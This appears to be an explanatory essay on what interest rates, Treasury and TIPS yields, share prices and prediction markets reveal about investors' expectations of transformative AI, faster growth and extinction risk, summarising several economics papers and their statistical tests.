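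The theory predicts that interest rates rise when people expect faster growth, but economists have had trouble finding this in the data. One reason is that most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so to calculate the real rate, researchers have to estimate what inflation investors expected. Many studies project past inflation forward. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023 this method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7 percent over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent.

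In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues use two other methods. The first takes real yields from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The second takes ordinary ten-year yields and subtracts forecasts of inflation over the same ten years. The firm Consensus Economics collected these forecasts from professional forecasters in 89 countries over about three decades. Both methods also subtract an estimate of the risk that the government won't repay, based on the price of insurance against default.

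Chow and colleagues then compare these real rates with forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Countries and periods with 1 percentage point more expected growth had real rates about 0.6 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, and about 0.2 points higher with the other method. The researchers put more trust in a second comparison, which relates changes in rates to changes in expected growth. They run it twelve times, once for each combination of two rate measures, two growth forecasts (consumption and GDP) and three intervals (between surveys, two years and five years). All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. On average, real rates rose 0.53 points when expected growth rose 1 point.

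If this estimate held for transformative AI, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real rate by about 15 points instead of 28. The effect would still be enormous. But the estimate comes from tiny changes in growth. To avoid outliers, the paper drops cases in which forecasts changed by more than half a point between surveys, and a move from 2 to 30 percent is 56 times as large as that. (The estimates keep the same sign, and most remain significant, when these cases are included.)

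Expected growth also explains very little of the variation in interest rates, between 1 and 10 percent in the twelve comparisons. This makes it hard for a forecaster to detect a modest change in beliefs about AI, although a sudden expectation of 30 percent growth would probably outweigh the other influences on rates.

The paper doesn't establish that higher expected growth causes higher rates. Its abstract claims this, but the section meant to test it, using announcements of new patents, contains only the words "In progress". According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realized growth. They contrast this with earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation and found a weak or negative relationship.

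The evidence on realized growth is thinner. Chow and colleagues plot real yields in the US, UK, Australia and Canada against each economy's growth over the following ten to twenty years, and higher yields tended to come before faster growth. However, the US data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two non-overlapping ten-year periods. Applied to the US yield at the end of 2022, the fitted relationship implies 2.6 percent annual growth over the next decade. Chow and colleagues say that this takes the numbers "far too seriously". The forecast also assumes that extinction risk had no effect on the yield.

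### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects interest rates, so Chow and colleagues look at how individuals respond to their own risk of dying. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

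These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they are a rough guide to how people respond to extinction risk. The AIDS treatment also made people healthier and more able to work, and a shorter career makes college a worse investment even for someone who doesn't discount the future. Someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, but would have no reason to if the children were going to die too. The response to extinction risk could therefore be stronger than the response to an individual's own risk.

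Evidence from the Cold War is more relevant to the question but harder to use. The 2023 essay says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, while the later paper says that the same kind of survey found they saved more. The paper cites a 1993 study of 431 Americans, but the study's title pairs diminished expectations of nuclear war with increased personal savings, so the essay is probably right. Either way, these are correlations, and most people expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, so some might save more to prepare for the aftermath.

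### Who would make the trade?

Low interest rates are evidence about AI only if someone who expects transformative AI can profit from betting on it. A common objection is that nobody can, because a trader who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to collect, and one who correctly predicts unlimited abundance will have no use for the winnings.

But a trade on interest rates can pay off before either happens. A thirty-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of 1 dollar and yields 1.6 percent costs about 62 cents. If other investors become alarmed or excited about AI and the yield rises to 3.6 percent a year later, the bond will cost about 36 cents. Someone who borrowed the bond and sold it at 62 cents can buy it back at 36 and spend the difference while money is still useful.

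This trader has to be right about when other investors will react, as well as about AI. If investors ignore the danger until the last few weeks, the trader has hardly any time to enjoy the profit, and if AI arrives without warning, the trader makes no profit. The reply works best for people who expect AI's effects to become obvious to everyone over several years, and less well for those who expect a sudden takeover.

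The benefit of borrowing money to spend today doesn't depend on what other investors come to believe. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow at low rates and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research. The debt will either be easy to repay after a boom or, if AI causes human extinction, never fall due. Most people can't do this on a large scale, however, because banks will lend against a house or a salary but not against a belief that transformative AI is near, and borrowers have to keep making payments in the meantime.

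The number of investors who would have to act also matters. One reader of the essay doubted that the market could price thirty-year debt correctly, because traders get almost no feedback on questions about the distant future, a bet on them ties up money for years, and the price depends on a huge number of people. The reader concluded that long-term yields mostly reflect broad intellectual consensus about growth.

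Chow and colleagues suggest that prices are, crudely, a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Suppose people with 5 percent of all wealth see a 50 percent chance that money will be worthless within thirty years, and everyone else sees no chance. The weighted average is 2.5 percent, which raises the thirty-year yield by less than 0.1 points, too little to notice. Hedge funds that shared the minority view could borrow heavily to make larger bets, but they would risk having to close them if yields fell for a while. So low yields can show that most wealthy investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but not what the best-informed investors think. Chow and colleagues are right that AI can affect rates without ordinary households understanding it, as long as investors in financial markets look ahead, but those investors must have enough money to move the price.

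Another reader objected that people who fear doom should "play to their outs", and doubted that they would borrow for a last spree. In a card game, playing to your outs means assuming, when you are losing, that the next cards will be the ones that can still save the game. This advice works in a card game because a hopeless hand is lost whatever the player does. It also works when choosing between two investments that pay on the same date, which is why extinction risk cancels out of their relative prices.

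Saving is different because someone who saves less enjoys the money before any catastrophe. Suppose a person with $\gamma$ = 1 and no impatience has 100 dollars to spend over two periods, and savings earn no interest. If they are certain to survive, they should spend 50 in each period. If they have an 80 percent chance of surviving to the second period, they should spend about 56 in the first, and with a 50 percent chance, about 67. They still save for the future in which they survive, but less than if survival were certain. Rates rise because many people make adjustments like this, without anyone having to spend recklessly. Real people may still not adjust their saving when they hear alarming forecasts, and the studies of individual mortality can't settle whether they do.

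### Who gets the gains?

The formula treats everyone as one typical person who receives an average share of economic growth. Once AI makes some people richer than others, rates could rise more than the formula predicts, or they could fall.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how households behave when they expect AI to do the work that people do now. The income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Households therefore compete to accumulate as much wealth as possible beforehand. In the baseline scenarios, where a household's share is proportional to its wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

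More saving normally lowers interest rates, but this rush to save would raise them because people are competing to own capital, which gives them a stake in the automated workforce as well as ordinary income. They accept a lower ordinary return on capital to get that stake, but will lend their money instead only at a high interest rate. They also cut their spending, which makes a dollar today more valuable to them relative to a dollar next year.

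If investors thought this way, low rates would be even stronger evidence that they didn't expect transformative AI soon. A high rate would be harder to interpret, because it could come from competition for ownership as well as from expected growth or extinction risk. But the effect depends on the assumption that wealth at one particular moment permanently determines who benefits. If people could buy a stake later, or expected the government to share the income from AI, they would have less reason to compete for ownership.

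Maresca's later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. Andrews and Farboodi explain that displacement causes the fall. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be among them.

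The formula shows how large this effect could be. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1, a typical person who shared fully in 11 percent growth would want an interest rate of 12 percent. If the people who buy bonds instead expect their own consumption to fall by 1 percent a year, they will accept a rate of zero. The rate depends on how much richer bond buyers expect to be, which can't be inferred from a forecast of growth for the whole economy.

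Chow and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They replied that even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend some of that future wealth early would dominate the interest rate. They also argued that growth above 30 percent would have to benefit the whole economy. The second argument is doubtful, since AI could in principle produce almost everything while its owners received the income.

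The first reply is stronger, but it assumes that the future elite can borrow. In Maresca's later model, shares earn over 20 percentage points more than safe bonds on average. Owners of AI would seem to gain by borrowing from worried workers at a rate near zero to buy more shares, and their demand for loans would push the rate up. The rate can stay low only if shares are risky enough to deter them, or if they can't borrow as much as they would like. Many people who will become rich from AI may not be rich yet, and a lender is unlikely to accept an expected fortune as security.

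The choice between these models affects how we should read a low interest rate. If most bond buyers expect to share in the gains from AI, low rates suggest that they don't expect a boom. But if they expect to lose their jobs, we should see low rates even if they are convinced a boom is coming.

### What will the money buy?

Even if everyone shared equally in AI-driven growth, rates might not rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People can get richer by having more of the goods that already exist or by gaining access to new ones.

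The difference matters because new goods give people something worthwhile to spend extra money on. Suppose people divide their spending equally among several goods, and each extra unit of a good is worth less the more of it they already have. If their total consumption rises tenfold with no new goods, they have ten times as much of each good, and with $\gamma$ = 1 an extra dollar is worth a tenth of what it was. If the number of goods also rises tenfold, they have the same amount of each good as before, and an extra dollar is worth as much as it is today. They would have no reason to save less, so interest rates wouldn't rise. The economist Philip Trammell, whose 2023 work Chow and colleagues discuss, showed that new goods can keep money valuable in this way however rich people become.

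Someone might save eagerly today if they thought that in 2040 money would buy an extra thirty years of healthy life. For growth to have no effect on rates, however, new goods would have to appear as fast as consumption grew. If consumption rose tenfold but the number of goods doubled, people would have five times as much of each, and an extra dollar would be worth a fifth of its present value. Past growth also came with many new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and rates still tended to be higher when expected growth was higher. New goods may be one reason why the measured effect is only about half a point of interest per point of growth. AI could invent things much faster than people have, so new goods might hold rates down more than they did in the past, but nobody knows by how much.

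A shared boom would also leave rates unchanged if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. This is an extreme assumption, and Chow and colleagues note that growth would still raise rates if people cared even partly about their own standard of living.

Neither of these arguments applies to extinction, which would still make saving pointless. So if growth had no effect on interest rates, a sharp rise in long-term rates would be much better evidence that investors feared unaligned AI. But a forecaster would have to know beforehand that growth had no effect, and they couldn't learn that from the rate itself.

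## What did prices do when new AI models were released?

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates tended to fall around the releases of major AI models between 2022 and 2025. Under the simple theory, rates should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. They studied changes in yields rather than their levels because nobody knows what the thirty-year yield would be without AI. Most other influences on the yield change little over a few weeks, and those that do change should roughly cancel out over enough releases. The method goes wrong if some other kind of news tends to arrive at the same time as new models.

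### Thirty release dates

The study covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Andrews and Farboodi listed the major new versions of each laboratory's main model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The list has 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. They avoided events such as earnings reports, which are more directly linked to financial results.

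Yields on both ordinary US Treasury bonds and inflation-linked ones, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), fell around the releases of new AI models. Between 30 trading days before a release and 30 after it, ordinary Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. On a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment, a 0.1-point fall in yield raises the price by about 3 percent.

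Some new models disappoint people, so the study also sorts the releases by how forecasts changed around the time of release. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median predicted date moved earlier for 17 "faster" releases and later for the other 13, the "slower" ones. Yields fell mainly around the faster releases. They fell less around the slower ones, by amounts that chance could easily produce.

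Yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the release. Some outsiders see models early. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Leaks could explain the timing only if investors heard about new models even earlier.

The releases also came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and if each has a window of 30 trading days on either side, an average trading day that year falls inside about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat the change in yields on any day as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. A day three days after one release and ten days before another gets a "three days after" effect and a "ten days before" effect. Adding up these daily effects gives the total change around a typical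 release. The calculation assumes that every release affects yields the same way, and 2025 has very few days that could show how yields move without AI news.

### Could it be chance?

With only 30 dates, a few unrelated events could produce a pattern like this one. Andrews and Farboodi check for this in three ways. One is a permutation test, which picks random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce such a large fall in yields, chance is an unlikely explanation.

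The permutation test assumes that the laboratories could just as easily have released their models on any other trading day of the year. This would be wrong if one laboratory's release made its rivals hurry. The time-shift test therefore keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it excludes the eight dates after July 7, 2025. The rank-correlation test checks whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward the most.

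All three tests cover many bonds, some of which would look significant by chance. The p-values in the table correct for this. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect on yields and the test's assumptions were true.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
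| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30 | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four permutation and time-shift results passes the usual 5 percent threshold. The evidence looked stronger before the correction, when the permutation p-value for the ten-year Treasury, for instance, was below 0.01 in the shorter window and 0.04 in the longer one. Choosing the better of two windows also gives a researcher two chances to find an effect, so the paper suggests doubling the smaller p-value. Doing so gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence from all 30 releases is only suggestive.

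The result for the 17 faster releases is harder to dismiss, since doubling the p-values gives 0.014 and 0.06. But this correction doesn't account for the choice of how to sort the releases, and another Metaculus question might have produced a different list.

Silicon Valley Bank's collapse on March 10, 2023, four days before GPT-4 came out, could have skewed the results, because investors were buying Treasuries for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the faster releases each time, although leaving out certain sets of two or three dates made the fall statistically insignificant. The estimates also have the same sign in each of three separate periods, and the fall at longer maturities stays significant after they control for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility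 and the tone of the news.

### Comparing two kinds of Treasury bond

Yields would fall if investors came to think extinction or unlimited abundance was less likely, because the SDF would then be less likely to be zero. Andrews and Farboodi test whether this alone could explain the fall by applying the price-ratio identity to an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond that pay on the same date.

Suppose a twenty-year Treasury yields 4.5 percent, a twenty-year TIPS bond yields 2 percent, and each makes a single payment at maturity. Per unit of payment, the Treasury costs about 0.415 and the TIPS bond about 0.673, so the ratio of the Treasury's price to the TIPS price is 0.616. If investors lower their estimate of the extinction hazard by 0.1 percentage points a year, the yields fall to 4.4 and 1.9 percent, both prices rise by about 2 percent, and the ratio stays the same. If investors instead expect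 inflation to be 0.1 percentage points lower, only the Treasury's price rises, and the ratio increases to about 0.628.

In the data, the ratio rose at longer maturities. The rise is marginally significant at the nine-year maturity and more significant at longer ones. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something besides the chance that money will be worthless, and the rise suggests they expected lower long-run inflation. The paper says it can "strongly reject" that a change in the chance of a zero SDF explains everything, but that wording is strong for a result that is only marginally significant at nine years.

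Extinction risk could explain most of the fall in yields even if the data showed a very clear rise in the ratio. In the example, suppose a lower extinction hazard reduces both yields by 0.1 points, and lower expected inflation reduces the Treasury yield by another 0.01. The ratio would rise slightly. With enough data, the test would then rule out extinction risk as the only cause, even though it had caused about nine tenths of the fall in the Treasury yield and all of the fall in the TIPS yield.

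The ratio can also move for reasons unrelated to beliefs about the future. Investors pay extra for ordinary Treasuries because they are easy to sell and to use as collateral. According to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, this "convenience yield" is typically between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. If it rose by 0.05 points around AI releases, a twenty-year Treasury would become about 1 percent more expensive relative to a TIPS bond.

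Splitting the releases into slower and faster ones makes the test less decisive. The gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, which contains the same information as the price ratio, narrowed at every maturity around the slower releases. Around the faster ones it narrowed only at longer maturities, and the change was marginally significant only at the longest. So the ratio moved partly because of releases that had little effect on yields. Yields clearly fell around 17 releases, and for those we have less reason to rule out a change in the chance of extinction or abundance as the main cause.

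### How much would investors have to change their minds?

To turn the movements into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which one typical investor prices all bonds. They apply it to forward rates, which are the interest rates investors can lock in today for lending that starts in the future. In the model, the change in the real forward rate for lending from year $k$ to year $h$ is approximately

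$$\Delta f = \gamma\,\Delta\mu + \Delta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 (h-k)\,\Delta\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is expected growth, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance), and $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty about AI's effect on growth. A change in $\mu$ or $\delta$ moves all the forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty affects distant years more, because an error in the growth rate compounds.

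They set $k$ at ten years because the data roughly fit the model from that point on. The rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around a release, and random dates produced a shift that low only 1.3 percent of the time. The last term hardly changed, so within this model greater uncertainty doesn't explain the fall. With $\gamma$ at 2, the fall could reflect a drop per release of 0.049 points in expected growth, a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or a mixture of the two.

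These numbers become implausible when we add them up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, so an investor who expected 2 percent growth before ChatGPT would have expected about half a percent by the end of 2025. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93 percent or more, or at least 26 percent per decade. The US thirty-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so without this risk investors would have had to accept about −1.3 percent. If the chance started at exactly 2.93 percent, investors would have ended 2025 certain that nothing extreme would happen, even though AI had improved rapidly for three years.

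News between releases could have pushed beliefs back, so the total may not match how much investors' beliefs changed over the whole period. The estimate is also unstable. In a September 2025 version of the paper, which used only releases from 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the chance of an extreme outcome changed by 0.208 points per release, more than twice the later figure. They now describe the model's assumptions as implausible and consider other explanations. Under most of these, yields can fall even though investors have become more optimistic about growth.

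### Richer savers

One of these is the displacement argument in Maresca's later model, where the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer. Another is that wealthy households save a larger share of their income than others, so if AI makes them wealthier, they will have more savings to invest, and interest rates may fall.

Caballero included this effect in the January 2026 version of his model of an AI investment boom. The people who own capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. In the long run, the interest rate is

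$$R = \frac{\rho}{1 + \theta W}$$

where $W$ is their wealth and $\theta$ is how strongly they value having it. If $\rho$ is 4 percent and $\theta W$ is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If their wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3 percent.

But this happens slowly. In the January version, the rate hardly changes when share prices jump at the start of the boom, and falls substantially only once firms are using AI widely. In the July version, Caballero finds that the rate rises during the boom, because investors expect high returns and firms want to invest more. It ends up lower only if enough investment happens before the optimism fades.

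A long-term yield depends on the short-term rates that investors expect over the bond's whole life, so an expected fall in rates twenty years from now could lower the thirty-year yield today. In that case, yields on bonds that mature soon should have risen or stayed the same. Around the faster releases, however, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. The savings argument also requires capital owners to have become wealthier, or at least to expect to, yet Andrews and Farboodi find no clear movement in the S&P 500 around the releases. Share prices are volatile enough to hide a small gain, but these data give the argument little support.

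### A safer government

Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields on US government bonds fall on good news about AI because the news makes the bonds safer. The discussion so far has treated these bonds as already safe. The government repays its debts out of future taxes, and faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than spending. They cite an official estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Much of that spending depends on the number of old people rather than on how rich the country is.

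They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of the government's debt. Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points according to the main part of the post, or by 1.01 points according to its notes. At those rates, 0.010 to 0.014 points of extra growth would be enough to lower yields by 0.1 points. So slightly higher growth could cause the same fall in yields that the typical-investor model attributes to much lower growth.

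Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI. But if yields respond this strongly to public finances, investors who expected AI to be only modestly useful could have produced the same movement.

The size of the fiscal effect is very uncertain, though. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that the government's surpluses over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so in their calculation the debt has value today only because they assume investors expect a great improvement after 2055. They also warn that Congress might give away any windfall through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Their revenue estimates are based on ordinary growth. If AI replaced workers, the government would collect less tax on wages and might not make up the loss by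 taxing the owners of AI.

Credit default swaps provide a more direct test of the fiscal argument. They pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price should fall when the borrower becomes safer. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Corporate bonds don't support the argument either. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the faster releases, but it narrowed slightly. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the same AI news could have made companies safer too, which would hide the effect.

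The swap evidence counts more against the default version of the argument than the inflation version. A government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce its debts instead of defaulting, and the swaps don't cover that loss. Better public finances could therefore lower Treasury yields by making high inflation less likely, without affecting the price of the swaps. The inflation version fits the long-term bonds, where expected inflation seems to have fallen. But it can't explain falling TIPS yields by itself, since TIPS already protect their owners from inflation.

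### More borrowing

AI companies also need to borrow, and this pushes yields up. Dallas Fed (2026) reports Wall Street estimates that companies will issue about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds during 2026. These bonds could expose investors to up to an eighth as much long-term interest-rate risk as US Treasury issuance does. In May 2026 the thirty-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed this partly to AI investment, and also to inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve.

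This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because yields can fall around releases and still rise over the whole year. But a forecaster can't use the falls around releases to predict AI's overall effect on interest rates.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields would fall after good news about AI progress but not rise after bad news. The bad news may not have been bad. On a second Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, forecasters raised the probability by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases, but even around the slower ones they raised it by 0.5 points. Nearly all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, however, because the forecast has stayed above 95 percent since the fall of 2023 and has had little room to rise.

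### Open and closed models

All the main models in the 30-date sample are closed, so users can reach them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 24 closed releases and 23 open ones and found that yields moved in opposite directions for the two types.

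| Change in thirty-year yield over the window | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | −0.13 to −0.18 points | +0.11 to +0.15 points |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 points | +0.07 to +0.09 points |

When he combined the open and closed releases, the average effect was close to zero. The implied changes in beliefs would then no longer be implausibly large, since the movements around the two kinds of release would mostly cancel out instead of adding up over three years.

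The Metaculus forecast moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so beliefs about the speed of AI progress can't easily explain why yields fell around one kind and rose around the other. Björkegren suggests that the difference could depend on who benefits. If a few companies control the best models, their owners may take most of the gains, and both displacement and extra saving by the rich would lower interest rates. If every firm can run its own models, many more firms may borrow to invest in them, which would raise rates.

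The evidence that yields rose around open releases is weaker than the evidence that they fell around closed ones. The p-values for the rise in ordinary Treasury yields are between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.01 or less for the fall. When he used median changes instead of averages, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce. He also divided the releases in other ways, including by model quality and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, and found no consistent differences. That conflicts with the other study, in which faster releases were important. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less significant.

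Overlapping dates make it especially hard to compare open and closed models. DeepSeek released its open model R1 on January 20, 2025, and Google and OpenAI released closed models on January 30 and 31. Most days in a 15-day window around any one of these releases also fall in the other two windows. The regression can divide the movement in yields between the releases only by assuming that all open releases have the same effect, all closed releases have the same effect, and these effects add up.

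### Share prices

Nvidia's share price showed no clear response to the 30 releases. It moved much as it did around random dates, except for brief periods early in the window, whether the Metaculus forecast moved to an earlier or later date. Investors may still have learned something about AI, since hope and fear can cancel out in a share price. They might also have expected the new models and bought the shares months before.

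Progress in AI can even hurt Nvidia. On January 27, 2025, its market value fell by a record $589 billion, which commentators blamed on the release of DeepSeek's R1 a week earlier. R1 raised doubts about how much companies would need to spend on AI. An average of price reactions to many releases could combine releases that increased expected demand for chips with ones that reduced it.

Comparing many firms gives a clearer result. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) asked a language model whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles to work out how exposed each listed US company's workforce was. Finally, they calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and betting against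 the least exposed fifth.

Over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of the most exposed companies outperformed those of less exposed companies by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. In a later version of the paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the total gain at 5 percent. The gap was about as large among companies in the same industry, so it doesn't just reflect technology companies outperforming the rest. Finance as a whole lost value, but the more exposed financial companies beat the less exposed ones. In real estate, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to use AI against them.

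This study relies on a single release, so any other news in those two weeks that favored companies with many office workers would also affect the result. The gap kept growing afterward and passed 9 percent by the end of March 2023. Investors may have taken months to understand how ChatGPT would affect different companies, but a longer period also includes more unrelated news.

Extinction risk roughly cancels out of a comparison between companies, so the 5 percent gain reflects what investors expected in futures they would survive. They may have expected the exposed companies to earn 5 percent more than before, relative to the others, in an ordinary economy with better software. In the earlier example of the chip maker and the supermarket, the ratio of their share prices would also rise by 5 percent if investors who had dismissed transformative AI began to give it a 6 percent chance, with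 no risk of extinction. The ratio would rise by the same amount if they gave transformative AI a 12 percent chance and thought half of those futures would end in extinction.

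## Would bets on the scenarios themselves do better?

If a bet paid out on one of the AI scenarios, forecasters would not have to guess what a chip maker will earn or why bond yields moved. Extinction is the hardest scenario to bet on, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

### Contracts that pay on extinction

Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if humanity goes extinct before 2030. Money is worthless after extinction, so the contract has no value to someone who plans to hold it to the end, however likely they think extinction is. The opposite contract pays 1 dollar if humanity survives. It pays in every future where the owner of a safe bond could spend the money, so it should cost as much as the bond. The risk-neutral probability of survival is therefore 100 percent.

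Real extinction markets don't trade at zero. Manifold is a prediction site where people mostly bet play money called mana. Under the rules of its market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, the answer is NO if at least one human is alive on January 1, 2030. The rules don't say when it would be YES. When a user pointed this out, the creator replied that YES was certainly the intent, but couldn't promise that anyone would be able to carry it out. In one scenario described in the comments, YES holders could still collect their mana because everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, leaving no biological humans.

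Apart from such cases, a YES share is worth only what a later buyer will pay for it. Someone might buy at 5 percent because alarming news could push the price to 10 percent next month, so the price partly measures where traders expect opinion to go. Others buy to express a view, which costs little or no real money in play-money markets.

Traders who think the price is too high have little reason to correct it. One user argued that a price of 14 percent for extinction wasn't absurd when the market had about seven years left. Anyone who disagreed could have bought NO at 86 and collected 100 in 2030, but would have earned only 2.2 percent a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that traders can earn more elsewhere, and says these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A price of 14 percent could therefore persist even if most traders thought extinction was practically impossible.

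Some markets can pay out only after extinction. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible for the AI* had nine traders, with Anthropic at 55 percent and OpenAI at 48 percent. Its creator listed it with similar markets in a LessWrong post, *AI Doom Markets* (Kendiukhov), where a reader called them "mana-weighted polls". That description seems right, and a poll of nine people isn't much evidence.

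Manifold reports that its forecasts are, on average, within 4 percentage points of the true probability. But it can only have measured this on questions that people were alive to resolve, and an error of 4 points would be larger than many people's estimate of extinction risk by 2030.

Scrooge McDuck suggests using markets on smaller AI disasters instead. In many fields, large disasters follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster less likely by the same factor. A forecaster could take market prices for disasters that leave survivors and extend the curve to extinction. The result depends heavily on the slope. If an AI disaster that kills a million people has a 10 percent chance, and the chance falls by half with each tenfold increase in deaths, a disaster that kills 8 billion has a chance of about 0.7 percent. If it falls by two thirds each time, the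 chance is about 0.1 percent. An AI that deliberately took over might not lie on the curve, because it wouldn't be a bigger version of an industrial accident.

### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures*, a post on LessWrong, describes a workaround that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world hasn't ended. If it does end, the pessimist has at least had the money to spend.

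Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks AI extinction is a fanciful worry, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for decades. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Under the detailed terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so the bet doesn't cover a future in which people lose control but survive. If Caplan dies before then, the money goes to his heirs.

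Let $p$ be the chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even, and $r$ the real return the pessimist would want for waiting if survival were certain. The bet runs for 13 years, so

$$100 = \frac{200\,(1-p)}{(1+r)^{13}}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

| Real return | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

So even if we knew Yudkowsky accepted the bet purely for the money, his acceptance could mean he gave doom at least a 50 percent chance or only a 6 percent chance.

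Ordinary loans make the bet even less informative, because nobody has to repay those after extinction either. If Yudkowsky could borrow 100 dollars from a bank at a real rate of 3 percent, he would owe about 147 dollars in 2030 instead of 200, in practically the same futures. The bank loan would be the better deal however certain he was of doom. Caplan, as the lender, had a similar alternative, because he could have bought an inflation-linked bond. He says he sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which 100 dollars doubles in 13 years. The chance of extinction cancels when he chooses between the bet and the bond, by the price-ratio identity.

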